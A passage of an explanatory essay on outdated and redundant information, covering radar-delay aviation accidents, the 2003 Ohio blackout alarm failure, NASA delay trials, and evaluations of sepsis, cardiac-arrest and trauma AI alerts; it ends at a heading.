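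The delay probably does not account for the whole 7 miles. According to MemphisWeather.blog (2010), the National Weather Service put the storm line's speed at 60 mph, which would carry it 5 miles in 5 minutes. Kenny, writing for the pilots' association AOPA, gives an estimate of 22 knots, or about 2 miles in the same time. New rain may have formed ahead of the line. If so, even a pilot who knew the data's true age and adjusted the storm's position for it would have expected the storm to arrive later than it did.

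The old image was only one cause of the accident. In findings reproduced in accidents.app's *Brownsville, TN, USA*, the NTSB criticised the pilot's decision to try to outrun the storm. It also listed risk factors for fatigue, since the pilot had been on duty overnight, but could not establish whether fatigue affected the decision.

The other accident occurred near Bryan, Texas, on 19 December 2011. AOPA reports that a Piper aircraft flying along the edge of an area of rain entered a developing shower and broke up, killing the pilot and four passengers. The last three radar images were probably all labelled 1 minute old when they arrived, although the data were about 6, 7 and almost 8 minutes old. The display probably showed the aircraft still clear of the rain. Because the shower was growing, its outline on the map was out of date even if its centre had barely moved.

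The NTSB found that pilots' guides and other industry literature discussed delays in general but did not explain how far the true age could differ from the age shown. Some people in aviation had noticed the problem much earlier. A writer in Air Facts Journal quotes his own April 2003 magazine article, which said nobody had been able to explain how the displayed age related to the radar sweep and that the difference might be 10 to 20 minutes.

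Such accidents continued despite publicity after 2012. On 3 March 2020, a Piper Malibu flew into a line of storms near Bishop, Georgia, killing the pilot and two passengers. Aviation Week reports that a controller had suggested a heading towards a gap in the line, but the pilot said it led into a build-up of cloud and that he could go straight through another gap. The controller agreed and warned of moderate rain a mile ahead. The line was moving at 25 knots and the pilot's radar image may have been 10 minutes old or more, so the gap could have moved about 5 miles. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had relied on outdated weather information.

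According to Aviation Week, almost every pilot now knows about the delay. If so, a general warning is not enough for someone who has to decide in a few seconds whether a particular gap in the weather is still there. The pilot would have to remember the warning, guess the information's true age and work out where the storm had gone, while flying in rain.

Research on cockpit radar suggests that its detail makes the problem worse. A sharper image locates a gap between storms more precisely, but only as of the time of the radar scan. In a 2004 FAA study described by Aviation Week, pilots spent more time looking at high-resolution images than at coarser ones, and the researchers concluded that sharp images are likely to encourage pilots to continue and try to fly around or between storms. Knecht and Frazier built a simulated display with moving radar images for *The Influence of Looping Next-Generation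 Radar on General Aviation Pilots' Flight Into Adverse Weather* (2015) because they were also concerned that pilots would use such a display to pick their way between storm cells.

### The Ohio control room

On the day of the blackout, the operators' tools did not show how old their information was. The account below comes mainly from *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, ran the part of the grid where the trouble started. Its operators could not watch thousands of measurements at once, so they relied on software that sounded an alarm and added a line to a log whenever something important changed.

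Soon after 14:14, the software stalled while processing one alarm. New events queued behind it until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. No more alarms sounded or appeared in the log, and the operators received no warning that the software had failed.

| Time | On the grid | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | | Last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm |
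| 14:32 | | A neighbouring company calls about the line; operators have no record of it |
| 14:54 | | Backup server fails 13 minutes after the main one |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the main server; alarms stay frozen |
| 15:19 | | The neighbouring company calls again |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line fails for good | No alarm |
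| 15:42 | | An operator tells computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | |

The first three lines to fail had touched overgrown trees. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, until they began to overload. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, so the operators would have had no reason to worry about its load beforehand.

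FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to other companies throughout. An operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have searched the individual screens for changes. That would have been slow, especially while both servers were down, when a screen could take as long as 59 seconds to refresh instead of 1 to 3.

When both servers failed, many of the paper charts on the control-room wall also stopped updating. The paper kept moving, but the pens drew a straight line at the last valid measurement. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this. The fault would have been much easier to see if the paper had stopped or the charts had gone blank.

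When the servers failed, the system automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostic checks showed every expected program running. The staff concluded that they had solved the problem and did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

### Why the operators discounted the phone calls

American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring company, owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line. The line had already reconnected when AEP first called FirstEnergy about it, so checking the current state of the switches would not have shown whether it had disconnected. The second call was stronger evidence because AEP now had confirmation from equipment at the site. FirstEnergy's operator replied that they had received no alarms and saw no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat some of its own correct records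 as a "fluke".

More calls came after Hanna–Juniper failed. Power plants reported voltage spikes, and an operator at the Perry nuclear plant said that something was clearly wrong. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect a fault, but on somebody else's system, because they were "not showing anything" on their own. A tree-trimming crew added to the confusion when it reported seeing a tree cause a fault but named the wrong line. The operator could see power still flowing on the line they named.

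The operators' reasoning would have been sound if the alarms had been working. When an alarm system reports nearly every failure, the absence of an alarm is good evidence that nothing has failed. A hypothetical example shows how much this depends on the alarms working. Suppose a neighbour's call makes an operator 90% sure that a line has failed, and working alarms miss only one failure in 1,000.

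| Chance the operator gives that the alarms have stopped | Chance that the line has failed, given the call and the silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 31% |

In the second case, the operator should also raise the estimated chance that the alarms have stopped from 5% to 34%. A report of a failure that the screens do not show is therefore a reason to test the alarms as well as check the line. FirstEnergy's staff had some reason to doubt the alarms because the software had failed before, but they had not seen it fail in this way.

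The operators also had few chances to combine what callers told them. They worked on opposite sides of a hallway, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely passed on what they heard. Many control rooms have a large wall map of the grid, which might have shown the failed lines, but FirstEnergy's had none.

### Old data elsewhere on the grid

The Midwest ISO, which oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid, had a similar problem. One of its tools still treated the Harding–Chamberlin line as in service after it failed, so it did not predict the overload that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would cause. Another tool, which normally updated every five minutes, had stopped because a technician had not properly restored it after servicing. The analyst went to lunch believing it was running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

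At 15:35, AEP asked its grid coordinator, PJM, to start arranging relief for the overloaded Star–South Canton line. Neither knew that the Hanna–Juniper line had failed three minutes earlier. They were still discussing options when Star–South Canton failed at 15:41. Such relief usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the Task Force calculated that it would have made little difference anyway.

Cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron could have stopped the cascade. Before 15:41, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service, according to the investigators' models. By just before 16:06, the operators would have had to cut 1,500 megawatts. With working alarms, they would have had an hour to act after the first of the three failures.

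The operators might not have acted even if the alarms had worked. When they recognised the trouble at around 15:45, they had about 20 minutes left, but they didn't disconnect any customers. They had no simulator training for such an emergency, and FirstEnergy had few switches for disconnecting customers remotely. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation responsible for North American grid reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The alarm failure still removed the operators' best chance to act.

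### Known delay, hidden delay and a stopped feed

People in the cockpit and the control room knew less than they thought about how old their information was. Astronauts far from Earth also have old information, but they know exactly how old it is. The three situations need different remedies.

| Situation | What the person sees | True age | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known delay | The correct age | Stays within a known range | Radio messages to a distant spacecraft |
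| Hidden delay | An age that is too low, or none | Higher than it appears | Radar mosaics |
| Stopped feed | The last value, or silence | Rises by a minute every minute | FirstEnergy's alarms and charts |

People can allow for a known delay in their plans and tools. If the delay is hidden, they first need to know the data's correct age. If a feed has stopped, they need to find out soon, because the data keep getting older. Experiments have measured benefits from tools for coping with known delays and from some kinds of age label. The case for heartbeat signals and expiry times rests on accidents and engineering logic, but no experiment or before-and-after comparison covered here measures how much they help.

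### NASA's trials with delayed messages

In May and June 2012, NASA used a Houston mock-up of a deep-space habitat to test how crews cope with a known communication delay. Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues report in *Autonomous Mission Operations* that crews of four worked through a two-hour schedule with help from flight controllers. Messages took either 50 or 300 seconds to travel each way. At 300 seconds, crews had to wait at least 10 minutes for the answer to a question.

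The crews faced five scenarios at each delay: one ordinary day, two with equipment failures and two with medical emergencies. They went through them first with tools like those on the International Space Station, which meant voice calls, procedures in static documents and simple alarms. They then repeated them with three additions:

- text messages
- electronic procedures that showed controllers which step the crew had reached
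- software that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended a procedure

With the standard tools, the crew's average workload rating rose from 3.25 at 50 seconds to 4.1 at 300 seconds, on a scale from 1 to 10 where anything above 3 is unsatisfactory. With the new tools, it fell slightly, to about 3. Crews and controllers both found coordination easier with the new tools and spent less time communicating, even counting text messages.

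The participants' comments suggest why. Crew members started new tasks while waiting for answers, then had to remember where they had left the old ones. One had to write everything down in case the ground asked for a repeat several minutes later. Text messages stayed on the screen until the crew had time for them. The diagnostic software reduced the need to ask, and one crew member finished the recommended procedure before the ground confirmed it was the right one.

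The tools probably helped less than the trials suggest. Each crew used the standard tools first, then repeated the same scenarios at the same delays with the tools being tested, so practice could explain part of the improvement. NASA tested the tools only as a package, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. Some controllers also found that the tools gave them more to monitor.

Neither the delay nor the tools had much effect on how many tasks crews completed. Frank and colleagues think the participants had spare capacity and worked harder, and that a longer delay would do more damage on a real spacecraft with more complicated systems. The measured benefits of the tools are therefore easier coordination and, for crews at the longer delay, less work. It is plausible but unproven that the tools would also improve performance in an emergency.

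### Labels that show the age of data

A correct label is the obvious remedy for hidden delay, and its wording matters. In one experiment, 21 participants compared pairs of radar images and judged how old each was and which was newer. They were fastest and most accurate when the label gave the age directly, as in "7 minutes old". They were slowest, and often wrong, when the delay was long and the label gave the time in UTC, the international standard that many weather products use. But a direct age counted from when the provider assembled the mosaic is still wrong, even though it is easier to read.

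Bass and colleagues describe two ways to show the age of the underlying data. A pilot could move a cursor over part of the map to see the age of the data there, or a second map could show the ages everywhere. Either would show how the age varies within a mosaic, though a pilot in rough air may not have time to look.

Experiments with COBALT, software for studying how people use automation, tested whether such labels help people decide when to trust an automated cue. Participants searched an aerial image for a red circle. On each trial they could choose an automated arrow, which appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, or an arrow from a human commander, which was always right but took 5 seconds. Before choosing, they saw the age of the data behind the automated arrow, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The automated arrow was wrong whenever the data were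 more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, fitted a computer model of human memory and learning to the choices of 16 participants. The figures below come from simulations with that model. The first row gives the results of choosing at random.

| Labels | Arrow right when chosen | Arrow wrong when rejected |
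|---|---|---|
| None, choosing at random | 70% | 30% |
| Age only | 77% | 48% |
| Age and number of sensors | 82% | 81% |

An age label alone helped somewhat, but more than half of the automated arrows the model rejected would have been right. Fresh data from a single sensor still produced a wrong arrow, which the age label could not reveal. The label for radar has the same limit, since a shower can form a minute after the scan.

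The task made the age of the data unusually easy to use, because ages ran from 1 to 36 hours and data always became useless at the same age. Storm data has no such fixed cutoff, so the benefit in the cockpit could be smaller.

Lebiere and colleagues also simulated automation that gets worse while its labels stay reassuring. They made some normally reliable arrows fail at random, which lowered overall reliability from 70% to about 63%. With age labels, the model turned to the commander on 40% of trials instead of 28%. When the same number of failures came in the first third of the trials, it did so on 49%. The labels didn't distinguish the bad arrows from the good ones, so the model rejected more good arrows too. Pilots who discover that an age label is unreliable may likewise stop using maps that would have helped them.

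### Heartbeats and expiry times

An age label on each alarm would not have helped FirstEnergy, because there were no new alarms to label. A heartbeat is a signal that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. If the signal stops, a separate program called a watchdog alerts the operators. While the heartbeat continues, the absence of alarms probably means that there is nothing to report.

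The heartbeat has to come from the alarm software, not just the server it runs on. FirstEnergy's restarted server passed the diagnostics at 15:08 while its alarms were still frozen, and it would also have passed a simple check that it was running. A better test sends an artificial event through the alarm software every minute and checks that an alarm comes out.

A single missing signal may only mean that the network lost it. If 1% of signals go missing at random, a watchdog that reacts to a single loss raises about 14 false alarms a day, while one that waits for three losses in a row raises about one every two years. Waiting delays the alarm by two minutes, which would have mattered little in Ohio because the slower watchdog would still have alerted the operators by about 14:18, some 47 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line failed.

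An early warning would also have made the repair easier. Only a full restart of the control system could fix the alarms, but the operators would have had even fewer working functions during the restart. When computer staff discussed a restart with them after 15:42, they decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state. They would have had a better opportunity to restart the system at 14:18.

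NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, which US regulators approved in 2016, now requires organisations like the Midwest ISO to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* sets the same requirement for companies that run transmission lines. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), the monitor must not fail together with the alarm software. Under these rules the warning goes to operators, whereas FirstEnergy's automatic pages went only to computer staff.

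Control-room software still fails. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020* cites 521 incidents that companies reported between October 2013 and April 2019. Reporting was voluntary, so the count cannot show whether failures became rarer. It also doesn't measure how often a heartbeat prevented something worse.

With an expiry time, the system marks or removes any value that has not been updated within a set period, so that a frozen reading no longer looks live. NERC's technical guidance lists measurements without a recent update among the problems that companies may need to flag for operators. An expiry time could have replaced the straight lines on FirstEnergy's charts with a warning. For phone alerts like those in Los Angeles, it could have stopped towers from broadcasting old messages.

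As with the river gauge, the right age limit depends on the hazard. A pilot who can tolerate an error of 5 miles in a storm's position needs data no more than 5 minutes old for a storm moving at 60 mph, but can use data about 10 minutes old for one moving at 29 mph. Removing an expired map could do harm, because it still shows roughly where the storms are. Fading it or covering it with a warning keeps that information without making it look current.

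Expiry times also depend on time stamps that show the true age of the data. Near Bryan, a 5-minute limit on the displayed age would have accepted all of the last three images, because each was labeled 1 minute old when it arrived. The same limit would have flagged all three if it had used the age of the radar data.

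## Sepsis and emergency-care alerts that may come after staff already know

A hospital alert can be correct and use current data but concern an illness that staff are already treating, whereas FirstEnergy's operators needed an alarm about failures that nobody in the room knew of. A redundant alert interrupts staff without giving them anything to act on, and a study that counts it as a success overstates how much the system helps.

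Many examples involve sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Patients who receive antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, so hospitals would benefit from a model that detects sepsis before doctors and nurses do.

### How a model picks up a doctor's suspicion

A sepsis model calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. The record contains measurements such as temperature and blood pressure, but it can also contain the tests and treatments that clinicians have ordered. A correct alert can therefore come about like this:

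1. A doctor examines a feverish, confused patient and suspects sepsis.
2. The doctor orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, and a test for lactate, which often rises in severe sepsis.
3. The orders enter the record. Patients with such orders often had sepsis in the model's training data, so the score goes up.
4. The doctor, who has by now prescribed antibiotics, receives an alert that the patient may have sepsis.

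Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data behind the prediction.

Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and a model flags 60 of them, but 40 of these only after antibiotics began. The developer can truthfully report that the model detected 60% of cases, but its alerts could have led to earlier antibiotics for at most 20%, and even that is generous. If doctors had already sent blood cultures for 12 of those 20 patients and were about to prescribe, the alerts could have sped up treatment for only the other 8.

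False alarms further reduce the share of alerts that could help. If the model also flags 340 patients without sepsis, 15% of its 400 alerts are correct, but only 5% are both correct and early enough to speed up antibiotics. Staff would have to read about 20 alerts for each one that could help.

### The Epic model before and after treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in a model from the health-records company Epic that many US hospitals use. They analysed 77,582 adult stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital set its alert threshold at 6.

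The researchers took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. They then evaluated the model with and without predictions made after that order. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

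| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model flagged 79 of every 100 patients with sepsis, but it flagged 59 of them only after staff had placed one of the orders or the patient had met the formal criteria for sepsis. For each of the 20 it flagged earlier, it also flagged about 19 patients who did not develop sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of the orders before the patient met those criteria.

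*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, misreads the AUROC of 0.87 as meaning that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients.

Clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, which reaches the Epic model through their orders, explains only part of the fall in its AUROC. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. When they removed the predictions made after an order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction is harder for both models because the record contains less information. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on file when the first sign of treatment appeared and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

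The cutoff was also strict, because a doctor may order a lactate test before being ready to prescribe antibiotics, and an alert at that point could still speed up treatment. But even when the researchers counted every prediction up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was only 0.55.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model in different workflows had published findings of benefits to patients. Such benefits are possible even if the Michigan figures are right, because an alert can remind a doctor to act on a suspicion of sepsis or inform a nurse who did not suspect it.

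### What developers ask the models to predict

Many developers train sepsis models to predict when a patient will meet a formal definition called Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the definition. Even a model that perfectly predicted, 4 hours ahead, when a patient would meet the definition would alert 3 hours after these clinicians wanted to start treatment. They might be slower on a busy ward than when reading vignettes, but probably not by enough to make the definition a good target.

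Epic has since released a second version of its model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, which is the usual method, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. In the second analysis, only 4% of the positive predictions were right.

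The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. A researcher can identify a patient's highest score in hindsight, but a nurse sees only the current score and doesn't know whether a higher one will follow. The study's cutoff was the onset of sepsis rather than the start of treatment, so even the lower figure may partly reflect clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis.

A higher alert threshold would reduce the false alarms. But according to EHRIntelligence, an earlier study of Epic's model found that higher thresholds missed too many cases and made late detection worse.

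Another approach is to leave out patients whose sepsis is already established. *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) describes models that cover only children who did not meet sepsis criteria in their first four hours of emergency care. The models predict whether these children will meet the criteria within the next 48 hours. Children who were plainly septic on arrival therefore don't count toward a model's measured performance. A doctor may still suspect sepsis in a child who has not met the criteria, so researchers would also need to compare the times of alerts and orders.

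### Why the TREWS result is not a trial result

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, is the usual counterexample to Epic's model. In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper, Adams and colleagues reported on its use at five hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, the system monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 whose sepsis it flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had better outcomes, including lower mortality, than patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time.

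The analysis excludes alerts that came after antibiotics, so it avoids much of the redundancy in the Epic figures. But the study did not randomly assign patients to fast or slow confirmation. Clinicians confirmed some alerts quickly for reasons that could also affect survival, such as a typical illness or a well-staffed ward.

An invented example shows how large a difference this can make. Among 1,000 patients with an alert, half have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians confirm 80% of the typical cases within three hours but only 40% of the confusing ones. In this example, quick confirmation helps nobody.

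| | Typical cases | Confusing cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 400 | 200 | 80 of 600 (13.3%) |
| Not confirmed in time | 100 | 300 | 70 of 400 (17.5%) |

Quick confirmation appears to save four lives per hundred patients even though it has no effect. Researchers can adjust only for differences that the records capture, and records rarely include how puzzling a patient looked at the bedside. A randomised trial would compare all patients whose staff could see alerts with all patients whose staff could not, regardless of how quickly anyone responded.

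Press coverage tends to omit this distinction. Scientific American described the study as a trial and said its results suggested that TREWS reduced mortality. The results are consistent with a real benefit but do not show how much of the difference in mortality TREWS caused.

TREWS does show that clinicians will respond to alerts they find credible. Following their feedback, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This gave up some lead time, but an earlier alert doesn't help if nobody reads it. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the system's 31,591 alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At one major health system, by contrast, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary.

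### Trials of sepsis alerts

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results, which depend a lot on what staff knew or did without the alert. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested a machine-learning alert in four children's emergency departments in Colorado. The alert used data from arrival and from two hours later to identify children who were not yet in shock but had a high predicted risk.

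The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which the departments switched on the alert one after another in random order. They could not give the alert to only half the staff because each patient sees several clinicians, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Of more than 200,000 visits, the analysis covered the 1,331 by children with suspected sepsis.

In periods with the alert, 39.0% of these children received antibiotics and a rapid infusion of fluid within an hour of suspicion, compared with 38.9% in periods without it. An alert that made a doctor suspect sepsis sooner might not change this measure, because the hour would also start sooner. Such an alert should still reduce the number of children who developed shock. The trial found no difference there either, but the estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from about half the odds of shock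 to two and a half times the odds.

The departments had been working to improve sepsis care for ten years. In CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), the investigators conclude that an alert should be a lower priority in similar hospitals but might help more where triage is weaker. Clinicians wanted to keep the alert to guard against a rare catastrophic miss, and the departments were using it six months after the trial.

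In a trial at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert seems to have helped most when staff might otherwise have overlooked a patient. The 2026 review reports that the median time from triage to antibiotics was 46 minutes with the alert and 50 without it, a small difference. But the share of patients still without antibiotics after three hours was 5.5% with the alert, half the 11.0% without it.

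Whether an alert is redundant also depends on who receives it. The same review describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which the system displayed a warning in the patient's record and automatically messaged a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. The doctor may already have suspected sepsis in many of these cases, but the pharmacist would not necessarily have known that a patient was about to need an urgent antibiotic. The study tested the two messages together, so the effect of each one is unknown.

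An alert that comes after the diagnosis can still help if it contains new information. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, a randomised trial, clinicians who already suspected sepsis received a page when a patient was at risk of missing part of the recommended three-hour treatment. The pages increased both the ordering and delivery of that care. The trial was too small to show whether this affected deaths, and many patients had negative cultures or stopped antibiotics early, so some of the extra treatment may have been unnecessary.

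The largest of these trials used no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* randomised the order in which 45 Saudi wards switched from silent alerts to visible ones. The alert came from a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, not clinicians' orders. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was lower with the visible alerts, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024), and staff were more likely to test lactate and order fluids for patients with an alert.

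NEJM Journal Watch notes that staff were trained to respond to the alerts and had to acknowledge them, so these requirements may have contributed as much to the benefit as the score did. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. In a stepped-wedge trial, more wards get the alert as time passes, so researchers have to separate its effect from other changes over the same period.

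A routine that requires a response may matter for other alerts too. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, includes a study by Gallo and colleagues of an alert that prompts a nurse and doctor to meet briefly when a patient is getting worse. They compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, because the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Those just above it needed an escalation of care 10.4 percentage points less often.

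Most studies of machine-learning alerts do not measure effects on patients. Only three of the 11 studies in a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, looked at outcomes in real use. Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it safely changes care, and cites a pooled analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. That result is encouraging, but the average combines alerts that gave staff new information with alerts that did not.

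### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes, long before an ambulance is likely to arrive. The emergency dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says and then explain how to give compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a speech model could help dispatchers in Copenhagen.

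The model turned the conversation into text and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly either displayed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or recorded it without showing it. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. After the researchers excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started compressions, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained.

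| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time until the model detected it | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant, and the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The alerts did not speed up recognition either. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one.

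One reason is that the alert was often redundant. Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But an alert can help only when the model detects an arrest, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests it detected. They probably responded to the same words that triggered the model.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points in the share of arrests that dispatchers recognised. The starting rate was 90.5%, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. A gain of 3 or 4 points would be worth having, but the trial was too small to detect it reliably.

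Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because 82% of the 2,581 calls assigned to show one were not confirmed cardiac arrests. People may stop responding to alerts with so many false alarms, as they may with public warnings that have similar false-alarm rates, but a dispatcher can check at once by asking whether the patient is awake and breathing. Dispatchers may have spent some of the 20 seconds doing this. As *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, the model gave no reasons for its prediction, so the alert did not help them check.

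Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests even with an alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that they should have given dispatchers more training and that the model needs to produce fewer false alerts. Obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests, but it would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That increases such dispatches by only 2.7%, so it may be worth it where ambulances are plentiful.

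The absence of an alert was even harder to interpret. The servers were too small, so the model did not analyse a quarter of all calls. Dispatchers could not tell whether it was running during a call, so the lack of an alert could mean that the model had found nothing, that the trial was hiding the alert or that the call was not being analysed. As in the Ohio control room, a visible indicator that the system was running would have let staff check for the last possibility.

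### Recommending early or waiting for more data

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support for decisions about badly injured children. Its 35 participants were surgeons, doctors and other clinicians from six US health systems. Each watched 12 simulated cases based on real patients, in which a voice reported the injury, the vital signs and then the examination findings over about 90 seconds. Participants had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery.

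They worked under three conditions:

- no AI support, in three cases
- a display that collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones, also in three cases
- the same display with a risk estimate and a recommendation on each decision after the report ended, in six cases

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors, and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. The table shows the share of correct final answers, grouped by when participants chose them.

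| Condition | Chosen during the report | Chosen after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 56% | 55% |
| Display only | 55% | 65% |
| Display and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

With the display and recommendations together, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no support, a statistically significant difference. The display alone had no significant effect, but it did not differ significantly from the display with recommendations. The experiment therefore supports combining the two, but it does not show that the recommendations account for the benefit.

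The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. Participants who were going to receive recommendations were more accurate even in answers they chose before seeing them. Part of this difference comes from sorting, because people who corrected an early mistake after the report moved into the last column, and the rest could be chance.

In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation (a third), the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Participants who saw the recommendation seldom changed their answers. They corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers already in place when a correct recommendation appeared, and abandoned 2 of the 31 correct answers in place when a wrong one appeared. Late advice therefore did little harm but left most mistakes uncorrected. Other experiments directly test whether clinicians should always judge first.

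Earlier advice would reach more people before they decide. In about half of all decisions, participants gave their first answer after hearing the vital signs but before the main examination findings. To advise them in time, an AI system would have to work from the same incomplete data, and it cannot prepare a recommendation in advance as it can for an X-ray. Mastrianni and colleagues call this an accuracy–time trade-off. An early recommendation can stop a team from preparing blood for a child who does not need it, but it is more likely to be wrong than a later one, which may arrive after the team has committed to a decision.

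They did not vary the timing, so the best moment is unknown. It may lie in between. For example, suppose clinicians who have already decided keep their answer and are right 55% of the time, while those who have not decided follow the advice.

| Recommendation arrives after | Clinicians still undecided | Advice correct | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 90% | 65% | 64% |
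| 60 seconds | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| 90 seconds | 30% | 80% | 62.5% |

In this example, the most accurate advice gives the worst result because it comes too late for most people. The example also leaves out the harm that delay does to the patient. Mastrianni and colleagues note that if the danger to patients comes from slow decisions, the advice may have to come before clinicians decide, even if that makes it less accurate.

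They suggest that AI could help a surgeon decide whether to wait for more information, such as a brain scan. The system could estimate how likely the scan is to change the recommendation, how long it will take and how the patient may change in the meantime. ACAS X uses a similar calculation to determine whether to delay an alert by another second, but its model of aircraft is far better than any existing model of an injured child's condition.

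### Ambulance crews and dispatchers

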